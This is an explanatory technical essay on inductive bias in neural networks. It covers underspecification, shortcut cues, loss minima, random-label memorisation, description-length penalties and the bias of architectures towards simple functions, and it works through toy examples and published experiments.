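# How data, loss functions and optimisers determine which program a neural network learns

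## What it means to say that a training set-up favours a program

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by doing arithmetic with a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Its architecture is the layout of that arithmetic, which stays the same while the weights change. Training starts with random weights and uses examples drawn from a training distribution, which determines what kinds of example appear and how often. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. An optimiser, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a relative of it such as Adam, then changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. The training set-up consists of the data, loss function, architecture, optimiser, starting weights and length of training.

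Training produces one set of weights, which determines both the network's function and its program. The function specifies the network's output for every possible input, including inputs that never came up in training. The program is the procedure the network uses to compute those outputs. Two different programs can compute the same function. For example, long multiplication and repeated addition both give the product of two whole numbers.

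Usually, many functions give the same outputs on the training examples but different outputs elsewhere, a condition known as underspecification. Inductive bias then determines which of these functions the network learns. Quintin, who publishes roundups of machine-learning papers, describes inductive bias as the various factors that incline a training process towards some types of model over others. A training set-up favours a program when these factors strongly incline training towards that program.

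### A classifier that has never seen a red square

Suppose a classifier learns from red circles, which carry the label A, and green squares, which carry the label B. It sees nothing else. Four rules fit these examples perfectly:

| Rule | Red circle | Green square | Red square | Green circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | A | B | A | B |
| Go by shape | A | B | B | A |
| A if red or a circle | A | B | A | A |
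| A only if red and a circle | A | B | B | B |

The training data covers the first two columns of labels, where all four rules agree. Adding more red circles and green squares, even a million, would not eliminate any of the rules.

A network with two weights, u and v, can show how training picks one of these programs. Colour is +1 for red and −1 for green, and shape is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The network computes a score, u × colour + v × shape, and answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The target score is +1 for A and −1 for B, and the loss is the squared difference between the score and the target. A red circle scores u + v and a green square scores −(u + v), so the loss is zero whenever u + v = 1. A red square scores u − v, which the training examples do not constrain.

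Now run the optimiser. Because colour and shape always agree in the data, a nudge to u changes the loss exactly as much as the same nudge to v, and gradient descent adds the same amount to both at every step. The difference u − v therefore ends where it began. Start at (0.1, −0.1) and training finishes at (0.6, 0.4), which gives a red square the label A. Start at (−0.1, 0.1) and it finishes at (0.4, 0.6), which gives B. With random starting weights the choice between colour and shape is a coin toss. (The bottom two rows of the table never come out at all. In this architecture a green circle always scores the exact opposite of a red square, so the two cannot share a label.)

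If colour is instead encoded as +2 or −2, as it might be if colour filled more of the image than the outline did, each training step moves u twice as far as v. From starting weights near zero, training ends near u = 0.4 and v = 0.2, so a red square scores 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6 and is labelled A. It gets the same label whenever both starting weights are smaller than 0.25 in size. The outcome is therefore no longer left to chance, and the set-up favours colour, even though the training labels are unchanged and each cue still predicts them perfectly.

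### From statistics to behaviour to programs

People who say that models reflect their training data usually mean that a model reproduces the statistics of that data. In a typical version of this reflection claim, Andrej Karpathy warns in *Software 2.0* (2017) that networks can fail by silently adopting the biases in their data. The claim is often true, but it doesn't help predict which rule a network will learn in the red square example, because all four rules reflect the data equally well.

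The behaviour claim is that the training set-up also makes certain behaviour likely on kinds of input that the data never contained. If T is the training set-up and f is a function, P(f | T) is the probability that training under T returns f. The claim is that this distribution over functions is far from uniform. T includes the rule for drawing the starting weights but not their particular values, which change from run to run. In the two-weight network with equal inputs, "go by colour" and "go by shape" each have probability one half. With the stronger colour input and small starting weights, "go by colour" has probability one.

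Nobody can calculate this by hand for a real network, but one can estimate it by training the network many times. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, drew random starting weights, trained until the network labelled every training example correctly, and recorded its labels on a fixed list of test inputs. They typically repeated this between 10,000 and 1,000,000 times per experiment and discarded the runs that never fitted the data. The share of the remaining runs that end in a given list of labels estimates the probability of that function. Formally, P(f | T) is the total probability of the starting weights from which the optimiser reaches weights that compute f. A "function" here covers only the test inputs, so it is coarser than the full table, and the tasks had only two labels. Even so, a list of 100 test inputs allows 2^100 different labellings,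 about 10^30. If all of them were equally likely, a million runs would almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

The program claim is stronger again: the set-up makes a certain internal procedure likely. Its distribution is P(π | T), where π stands for a program. The two are linked, because the probability of a function is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that compute it:

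P(f | T) = Σ P(π | T), summed over every program π that computes f.

The distribution over programs therefore determines the distribution over functions, but not the reverse. The equal-input network provides an example. With weights of (1, 0), it uses only colour. With weights of (0.6, 0.4), it uses both colour and shape, and colour determines the label when they conflict. Both sets of weights give the same labels to all four kinds of object, but by different procedures. Their labels differ only on new inputs, such as a grey circle whose colour reading is 0. The colour-only weights give it a score of zero, which gives no label, while the mixed weights label it A.

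### Whether the claim is trivial

A sceptic can reply that it means nothing to say a training set-up favours a program. If every ingredient is fixed, including the random seed (the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices), training produces the same weights each time, so the set-up obviously determines the result. A shuffle also determines the order of a pack of cards, but nobody thinks that shuffles favour a particular card.

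Saying that a training set-up favours a program must mean more than that training is deterministic. The claim has content if someone can predict the outcome in advance, and if the outcome stays the same under changes that ought not to matter, most obviously a change of seed. The prediction must also rest on something other than the outcome. "Networks learn simple rules" is empty if "simple" means whatever networks turn out to learn. The equal-input network fails the seed test, but the outcome for the network with stronger colour is predictable and stays the same across seeds.

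In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested real networks on a task very close to the red-square example. They built a training set of small synthetic images of simple objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any one of the four was enough to predict the correct one of three labels. Then they tested the networks on images where the cues disagreed. A network that uses only colour scores 100% when its answers are graded by colour, and one in three when they are graded by shape, size or orientation.

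The networks favoured colour by a wide margin. A plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all scored near 100% on it, even though the transformer used a different optimiser from the other two. The feedforward network and the transformer ignored the other cues almost completely, while the convolutional network relied a little on each. Ten runs from different random starting weights gave much the same ranking. Scimeca and colleagues also started the convolutional network at increasing distances from weights that relied on shape, size or orientation. The further away it started, the more training led it to rely on colour.

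The result therefore holds across random seeds, and a separate measurement suggests that it was predictable. Scimeca and colleagues tested how many weights a network from one family needed to learn each cue by itself with a training error under 1%. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the most they tried. The number of weights is a rough measure of a cue's complexity, but it is independent of which cue a network prefers, and it ranks the cues in the order in which the convolutional network adopted them. When they removed colour as an option, size became the preferred cue, which also fits this ranking.

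This evidence is limited. The explanation ranks only four cues, and Scimeca and colleagues proposed it after seeing the networks' preferences. Their own estimate of how much perturbation each solution can withstand puts shape ahead of size, the reverse of the order the networks preferred. When they repeated the experiment on photographs of faces, the networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, but none of the three cues accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on the kind of data they had trained on. The networks were apparently also using a cue that nobody had labelled, which a theory that ranks only the listed cues cannot explain.

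Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a similar order by looking inside the networks. When two cues both predicted the label perfectly, colour was easier to read off from the trained network's internal activity than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The less readable cue was sometimes even harder to read off than it had been before training. The preference for shape over texture depends on the whole set-up, including the data, and does not hold for neural networks in general. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are known to rely on texture where people rely on shape.

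Other real systems fail the seed test, at least in part. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained production-grade models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of outcomes from health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the seed. Performance on ordinary test data stayed the same, but performance on stress tests, which probe how a model behaves on inputs that matter in practice, varied from run to run. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that 86% of papers on classifying medical images run a high risk, above 5%, of wrongly declaring one method better than another. It then adds the variation between seeds to the calculation, which further increases the evidence needed to show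 that one method is better.

A training set-up can favour an outcome more or less strongly, depending on how specifically we describe that outcome. For example, it can be nearly certain that the network will learn to classify scans by colour, while the label it gives one particular blurry scan still depends on chance.

### Short programs and learned programs

The idea that a learner should hold a distribution over programs predates these networks. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed assigning a sequence of symbols a probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, print it. In the usual form of the idea, a program n bits long gets the weight 2^−n, so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. The learner rules out every program that contradicts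 the data and divides the probability among the rest in proportion to their weights. This gives a distribution over programs given the data, with an inductive bias that comes entirely from program length.

Solomonoff acknowledges in his abstract that the paper contains few rigorous results, but later work supplied them. The main one, as Vitányi summarises it in *A General System for Machine Learning*, is that a single "universal" distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. Nobody can compute this distribution, and even a crude version that tries all programs up to some length quickly becomes impractical. With an alphabet of 10 symbols, as *LLM-ERM* (2025) calculates, there are already 10^20 programs of length 20. A smaller problem for settling the red square example this way is that whether "go by colour" is shorter than "go by shape" depends on the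 machine. On a machine with a built-in instruction for reading colour, "go by colour" is shorter. The choice of machine stops mattering over a long stream of data, but with only two kinds of object it can determine the result.

In "Software 2.0", Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, compares training a neural network to compiling source code into a program. The source code is the dataset plus the architecture. The architecture defines a region of program space, training searches that region, and the weights are the compiled result. When the program makes mistakes, the programmer adds examples. The analogy caught on, and the engineer James Betker later took it to its extreme by claiming that the dataset decides everything. But the analogy is imperfect, because ordinary source code determines what the program does with every input, whereas a dataset specifies only what it should do with the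 inputs it contains. A dataset with no red squares doesn't specify what the program should do with one.

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can do equally well on the training set while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and will then behave differently on new kinds of input. They compare AI development to industrial chemistry. Engineers control the ingredients and can predict the test loss, much as a chemist predicts a yield, but they do not know in advance what properties the trained network will have. To predict those properties, they would need to understand how patterns in the data become structure inside the network. According to *Simple versus Short*, a related essay, this would require knowing both the computational structures latent in the data and the inductive biases of training.

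Furman makes the boldest claim in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), hypothesising that deep learning works because it is a feasible search for simple programs that explain the data, something like Solomonoff's ideal reached by a different method. The best direct evidence comes from a few networks whose programs researchers have read from the weights. However, *LLM-ERM* reports that transformers trained by SGD can fit their examples and still miss the short rule that generated them, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

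Furman grants that a neural network is trivially a program in the sense that it runs on a computer. The hypothesis is about a different program, the one that training builds out of the weights. Furman distinguishes this effective program from both the weights themselves and the function it computes, and compares the network to a type of chip that leaves the factory as a generic grid of logic components, which an engineer then configures into a particular circuit. The architecture corresponds to the grid, and the effective program corresponds to the circuit.

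Furman defines a program, independently of any programming language, as a solution built by composing simple pieces that each operate on only a few inputs. A logic gate takes two or three bits, and a Turing machine reads one cell of its tape at a time. Without the limit on inputs, a single piece could take in the whole input and store an answer for every case, so a lookup table would count as a program. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect learned programs to be less tidy in practice, often behaving like ensembles of partial programs and rules of thumb.

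Furman admits that the definition leaves a hard problem open. Programs are discrete, whereas weights vary smoothly. If the equal-input classifier's weights move smoothly from (1, 0) to (0, 1), always summing to 1, the function changes at (0.5, 0.5), where a red square stops being classified as an A. There is no equally definite point where the program changes. The network doesn't use shape at (1, 0) and does at (0.6, 0.4), but it is unclear which procedure (0.99, 0.01) belongs to, and any border between the two would be arbitrary. Furman concludes that the hypothesis needs a mathematical account of the space of programs, which does not yet exist. Until then, researchers can estimate P(f | T) by training many networks and counting how many learn f, but P(π | T) has a clear meaning only where someone has examined how the networks work and can say which procedures to count.

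## What the data and the loss function settle, and what they leave open

The data and the loss function together settle exactly which outputs are best for the inputs in the data. Classifiers and language models mostly train on a loss called cross-entropy. The network gives each possible outcome a probability, and its loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms.

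### The minimum of the loss

Suppose that an input leads to the outcome y with true probability p(y), and that the network gives y the probability q(y). The average loss on that input is

−Σ p(y) log q(y).

Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits this into two parts:

−Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

The first part is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is and does not depend on the network. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's probabilities from the true ones. It is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for any positive t, and so minus the divergence, Σ p(y) log [q(y)/p(y)], is at most Σ q(y) − Σ p(y), which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when q and p agree on every outcome, so the expected loss has a single lowest point, where the network reproduces the true conditional distribution.

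If people continue a phrase with one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, a network that gives the more common word a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611 nats, which is the entropy. The average loss rises to 0.693 nats for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.765 for a prediction of 0.9, so the divergences are 0.082 and 0.154. Both predictions are off by 0.2, but the overconfident one adds nearly twice as much loss.

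A different loss can have a different minimum on the same data. Say that the same input appears three times, with the values 0, 0 and 9, and that the network must answer with one number. Under squared error, an answer of 3 costs 9 + 9 + 36 = 54, while an answer of 0 costs 81. Under absolute error, 3 costs 12 and 0 costs only 9. The best answer is the mean, 3, in the first case and the median, 0, in the second. Merely counting mistakes would settle less than either. In the 70/30 example, every network that puts the commoner word above 0.5 makes the same mistakes, whether it says 0.51 or 0.99. (The loss also affects how the optimiser moves among equally good solutions, which is a separate matter.)

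### Where the guarantee stops

Over a whole training distribution, the expected loss is the average of these losses, weighted by how often each input appears. An input that never appears, like the red square in the colour-or-shape example, has a weight of zero, so the network can give any output for it and still minimise the expected loss. If an input appears once in a million examples, the network can be badly wrong about it and barely increase the expected loss.

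Real training also uses a finite sample, so the sample's frequencies replace the true probabilities. If the more common word happens to appear 72 times in 100, the loss is lowest when the network gives it probability 0.72. If an input appears only once, the loss is lowest when the network gives probability 1 to its label, even if that label is wrong.

The formula also depends on the network only through its outputs. Two programs that compute the same function have the same cross-entropy on every dataset, so no amount of data can make this loss lower for one than for the other.

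In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues illustrated the gap with an epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determines only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 1.2 with D = 1. But the epidemic with D = 10 peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the one with D = 1 peaks at about 1.5%. They fitted the model to data simulated from that same model, so its assumptions were not at fault. The forecast depended on the value of D from which gradient descent started.

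An ordinary test set can't reveal underspecification, because the competing predictors do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The copies differed much more on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, where accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

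Other failures on new inputs occur because the data and the loss do settle which rule the network learns, but the rule is wrong. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous. A classifier trained on such photographs can lower its loss by using the ink, which reflects a doctor's judgement that the rest of the image may not contain. Retraining this classifier with a new seed won't fix it, although doing so might, by luck, fix an underspecified one.

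### Why a learner needs a bias

A learner with no inductive bias could not generalise at all. A simple version of the no-free-lunch theorem shows why. When every label is yes or no, each function that fits the training data can be paired with one that differs from it only on a chosen input outside that data. One function in each pair labels that input yes and the other labels it no, so if all functions are equally likely, every learner is right about it exactly half the time.

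But real data does not come from a function drawn uniformly at random. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay against one argument that AI systems will come to deceive their developers, illustrates how far off the uniform assumption is with a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training data. A function drawn uniformly from these would get about one in 20,000 new problems right. Real networks generalise on this task, so SGD does not draw uniformly from the functions that fit.

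The objection is correct about data, but a learner still needs a bias. Regularities in the world help only a learner that is already biased towards regular functions. Mingard and colleagues argue that a bias towards simple functions helps because many of the processes that people model with neural networks are simple.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) bounds the error of a learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with the data. If the true rule takes 100 bits to write down, the learner's choice can be no longer than 100 bits, and at most 2^100 rules are that short. A rule that errs on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 0.99^m chance of fitting m independent examples. With about 7,400 examples, the chance that any rule this short fits them all despite erring on more than 1% of inputs falls below 1%. In general, the number of examples needed grows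 in proportion to the length of the true rule divided by the acceptable error rate.

That is a strong result, but it covers only new inputs from the training distribution, so it does not apply to the red square. Also, the only fact about short rules that the proof uses is that there are few of them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that a small class made entirely of complicated rules would get the same guarantee. Which rules count as short also depends on the encoding, as it does for Solomonoff's programs.

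### Networks that fit the data and fail

Real networks can represent, and training can reach, solutions that fit the training data but do not generalise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing the labels of a training set with random ones. They trained a convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the true labels and no regularisation (extra measures against overfitting), the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on test images. With random labels, it still reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, which is chance level. They had not retuned the optimiser, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of a million random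 labels spread over 1,000 categories.

The usual forms of regularisation did not explain the difference. Adding random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised test accuracy with true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with its regularisers on. An exception was AlexNet, an older convolutional network, which failed to converge on random labels when Zhang and colleagues turned weight decay on.

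Random labels show that a network can memorise, but they don't quite show that training on true labels could have gone wrong, because random labels have no solution that generalises. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes an experiment that does show this. Tom Goldstein and colleagues kept the true training labels and added a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks classified the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD on the same problem scored 98.5%. The essay also reports that the bad solutions usually lie close to the good ones in weight space. Because the added term changes the training set-up, the experiment shows that bad solutions are available but does not measure how often ordinary training would find one.

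### What later work made of the random labels

Before these experiments, the standard explanation of generalisation was that a learner does well on new data when it can reach only a small class of functions, or when it trades some fit for simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why neither applies here. If the network could reach only a small class, it could not have fitted the random labels. It also doesn't trade away any fit, since its training error is zero. If 10% of labels are pure noise, no classifier can err on less than 10% of new examples, so a network with zero training error always has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between training and test error, however much data it is trained on. A bound on that gap that shrinks to zero as the data grows therefore cannot hold for this network.

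*Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) found the same phenomenon in models other than deep networks, including linear ones. It also showed that none of the properties commonly used to explain good generalisation, such as small capacity, stability or flat minima, is necessary for it on a given problem, although any one of them may be sufficient. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) judged that extensive research had improved understanding but had not produced a satisfactory explanation.

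Some explanations focus on which functions a network is likely to represent, rather than which it can represent. Mingard and colleagues estimated that functions fitting the same training set differ in probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude, with most of the probability on simple functions that generalise well. On this account, a network memorises random labels because nothing simpler fits them. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the step from "simple" to "generalises well". They argue that the classical theorems concern the size of a class of functions, and they know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual function to its performance on new data. Without such a theorem, expecting simple functions to generalise well relies on an unstated assumption about the world.

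Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, have since offered a bound based on how much a single network has absorbed. They divide the training set into blocks, train on the first few, and record how many bits it takes to encode the next block's labels using the network's predictions. They repeat this to the end of the data, add up the bits, and subtract the number that the final network needs to encode all the labels. The remainder, called the regret, represents the information that training had to put into the weights.

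A rough calculation shows how this separates true labels from random ones in the random-label experiment. A random label from ten classes takes at least log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits to encode on average, whatever the network has learned from earlier labels. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that comes to about 166,000 bits. Nearly all of this is regret, because the final network has memorised the labels and needs almost no bits to encode them. With true labels, the later blocks take few bits. Yang and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between the regret and the gap between training and test performance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

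The correlation is less surprising than it looks, because the network predicts each block's labels before training on that block, so the regret already includes a running test of generalisation. The proof also measures description length using the distribution of weights that the training procedure produces, so weights have a short description if the procedure is likely to arrive at them. This measure is useful for a bound but does not identify a kind of simplicity that one could know in advance.

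### A loss that counts the bits in the network

Another response is to include simplicity explicitly in the loss. With base-2 logarithms, cross-entropy is the number of bits needed to transmit the data to someone who already has the network. Under the minimum description length principle, the best network minimises the sum of this number and the number of bits needed to transmit the network itself. Memorising a coincidence in the data then lowers the loss only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds to the description of the weights.

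Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, applied this to the formal language aⁿbⁿ, in which each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They generated strings by adding another a with probability 0.7 and stopping with probability 0.3. During the a's, the correct prediction is therefore always a 70% chance of another a and a 30% chance that the a's stop. After the first b, the rest of the string is certain. They built an LSTM by hand, which is a network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a small memory. Their LSTM counts up for each a and down for each b, and it is correct for every n.

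Then they trained networks of the same architecture in 3,360 configurations, varying the training set size, penalty and random seed. The best network was trained on strings up to n = 21. It handled every string correctly up to n = 72, but from n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. On test strings with n up to 1,500, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right.

Poor search was only part of the reason, because a wrong network could also have a lower training loss than the correct one. The derivation above shows that the hand-built network has the lowest possible cross-entropy over everything the language can generate. But the frequencies in a sample of 950 strings are not exactly 70/30, and a network can lower its training loss by fitting the difference. One trained network reached a training loss of 0.357, against 0.358 for the correct one, and scored 65% on the test. The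 usual penalties put the correct network much further behind. L1 adds up the sizes of the weights and L2 adds up their squares, and the hand-built network needs weights of 127 to switch its memory cleanly. With a modest L1 penalty, its loss was 250, against 17 for the best trained network.

Lan and colleagues' description-length penalty is based on the number of bits needed to write each weight as a fraction. Under their code, a weight of 127 takes 19 bits and a weight of 1/10 takes 13, but 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000, takes 57. L1 and L2 would penalise 0.02234 the least of the three. With the description-length penalty, the correct network scored about 3,920 and the best trained one about 5,880, where lower is better. In the slice of weight space that they examined around the correct network, the minimum was at that network under this penalty, but at networks that made mistakes under L1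 and L2.

A slice cannot rule out a better-scoring network elsewhere, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison is also somewhat lopsided, because they chose 127 partly for its short encoding, whereas nothing in gradient descent favours simple fractions.

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence that the penalty helps when a search uses it. Its networks learned aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and addition, among other tasks, and many were small enough to be formally proved correct on inputs of any length. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to six languages. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates networks and keeps the better scorers, and put a correct network into the starting population. The table shows how far the winning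 network's test loss was above the theoretical optimum.

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty, size limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched parentheses | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Small fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

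Description length did best on every language, but it did not always keep the correct network. For parentheses and brackets, the selected network took 327 bits to describe, while the correct one took 579. The smaller network fitted the training data slightly worse, but its total for network and data was lower. It did 2% worse than the optimum on the test. So on that sample the correct network was not at the minimum of this loss either. A larger sample would give the fit more weight relative to the size of the network. When Abudy and colleagues fixed the architecture and let only the weights change, the gap for this language disappeared.

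Gradient descent can't use this penalty, because the number of digits in a fraction changes in jumps as the weight changes. For three of the languages, Abudy and colleagues instead started gradient descent at a correct network and trained with the ordinary losses. Every time, training moved the network away from the correct solution. The final test gaps were small without a penalty, between 0.1% and 1.0%, but reached 5% with L1 or L2.

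Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, constructed a smooth description-length loss that gradient descent can use. They tested it on transformers, with the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Weights that they set by hand took about 870 bits to describe and gave 100% accuracy on strings longer than those in training. Training with the same loss from random starting weights produced networks that fitted the training set perfectly, but took about 2.8 million bits to describe and scored 60.4% on the longer strings, compared with 56.4% for ordinary training. The new loss favoured the correct solution by a factor of about 3,000, but the optimiser never got near it. In a simpler test on a two-layer network, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the failure to the scheme for encoding the weights. A short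 description needs the weights to gather around several distinct values, but these clusters collapsed into one during training.

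## How a network's architecture favours some functions before training

An architecture can make one function likelier than another before the optimiser has taken a single step. The two-weight classifier from the colour-and-shape example is small enough to show this exactly. Draw u and v at random from the same bell curve around zero, skip training, and record how the network labels the four kinds of object. With equal inputs, only four labellings ever occur (go by colour, go by shape, and the reverse of each), and each has a probability of one quarter. Encoding colour as +2 or −2 changes the odds. The network now goes by colour whenever 2u exceeds the size of v, which on a plane with axes u and v is a wedge of about 127 degrees. The wedge for "go by shape" is only 53 degrees. So among random networks that happen to label red circles A and green squares B, about 70% go by colour. (Training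 from small starting weights gives the colour rule every time, because the loss demands an exact score as well as the right sign.)

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with them. P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. It depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the random weights, whereas P(f | T) also depends on the data and the optimiser. The architecture can affect P(f) by ruling functions out, as it does for 12 of the 16 possible labellings here, or by giving some functions a larger share of weight space than others.

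### Ten billion random networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured P(f) for a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a string of 128 bits, one output for each combination, and there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that the network could express almost all these functions, so any pattern they found would reflect unequal shares of weight space.

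They then drew random weights, recorded the resulting 128-bit string, and repeated this up to ten billion times. Some functions appeared very often, though the chance of seeing any string twice would be less than one in 10^18 if every function were equally likely. The measured probabilities covered as wide a range as the sample size allowed. Different distributions of random weights gave nearly the same curve.

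The probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, under which the function at rank r has probability 1/(r ln N), where N is the number of functions. Here ln N is about 89, so the most common function should appear in about 1.1% of random networks and the tenth most common in about 0.11%. The formula has no adjustable constants. If it holds for even the rarest functions, P(f) varies by a factor of about 10^39. That figure is an extrapolation, because ten billion samples are too few to measure probabilities far below one in ten billion.

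The measure of complexity was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is related to the method behind zip files. It roughly counts the new patterns in a string read from left to right, so 128 zeros score low and the results of 128 coin tosses score high. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. A function's probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical expression for it and with two measures of how readily its output changes when its input does.

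### The exponential bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this pattern because of a general result about maps from inputs to outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that prints f's table of outputs. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. With a = 1, each additional ten bits of complexity lowers the upper bound on the probability by a factor of about a thousand.

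The bound is easiest to derive with finitely many weight settings, all equally likely. A compression code can give each function a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so more common functions get shorter codewords. Anyone who knows the architecture can reconstruct this code by running through all the weight settings. The codeword and a description of the architecture therefore specify f, so K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) + c, where c covers the architecture. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c), which means that a function that random networks often compute can't be very complex.

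The bound only sets an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can still be rare. It also doesn't prove that networks are biased, because a network that computed all 2^128 functions equally often would satisfy it too. No program can calculate K(f) in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel–Ziv complexity instead. For strings of only 128 bits, it is also far from clear that c is small enough to ignore. In this experiment, the support for the bound comes more from the measured fit than from the theorem.

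For larger networks they calculated a different quantity, P(U), the probability that random weights get every label in a training set right. A theorem then limits the average error ε of a learner that draws random networks until one fits all m training examples. With confidence 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

Valle Pérez and colleagues split each image collection into two classes and used 10,000 training images. For a convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the formula gave an upper limit of 13.4% on the error, and the trained network's error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs, the limit was 48.5% and the error 32.0%. These limits imply that random weights get all the MNIST training labels right with a probability of about 10^−620, and all the CIFAR-10 labels with a probability of about 10^−2,880, compared with about 10^−3,010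 for coin tosses. Before training, the network is therefore far more likely than coin tosses to label all the digits correctly, and its advantage on the photographs is much smaller. When they replaced some of the labels with random ones, this probability, P(U), fell by many orders of magnitude and the error rose, as in the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

The estimate of P(U) uses an approximation based on infinitely wide networks. The limit also applies to ordinary training only if the optimiser finds functions in roughly the same proportions as random weights do, which is a separate question.

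Depth also affects the bias. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) measured simplicity by how lopsided a function's outputs are. A function that gives 0 for nearly every input has low entropy, while one that gives equal numbers of 0s and 1s has the highest entropy. They proved that, for infinitely wide networks, the bias towards lopsided functions grows with the number of ReLU layers.

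### Weakening the bias

A correlation between frequency and simplicity does not show that this bias is the reason networks generalise, because some other property of the networks could be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested this by changing the strength of the bias. They used networks built with tanh, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU, and varied σ, the spread of the bell curve from which the starting weights come. When σ is large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias towards simple functions weakens. (In ReLU networks, changing σ barely affects the bias.)

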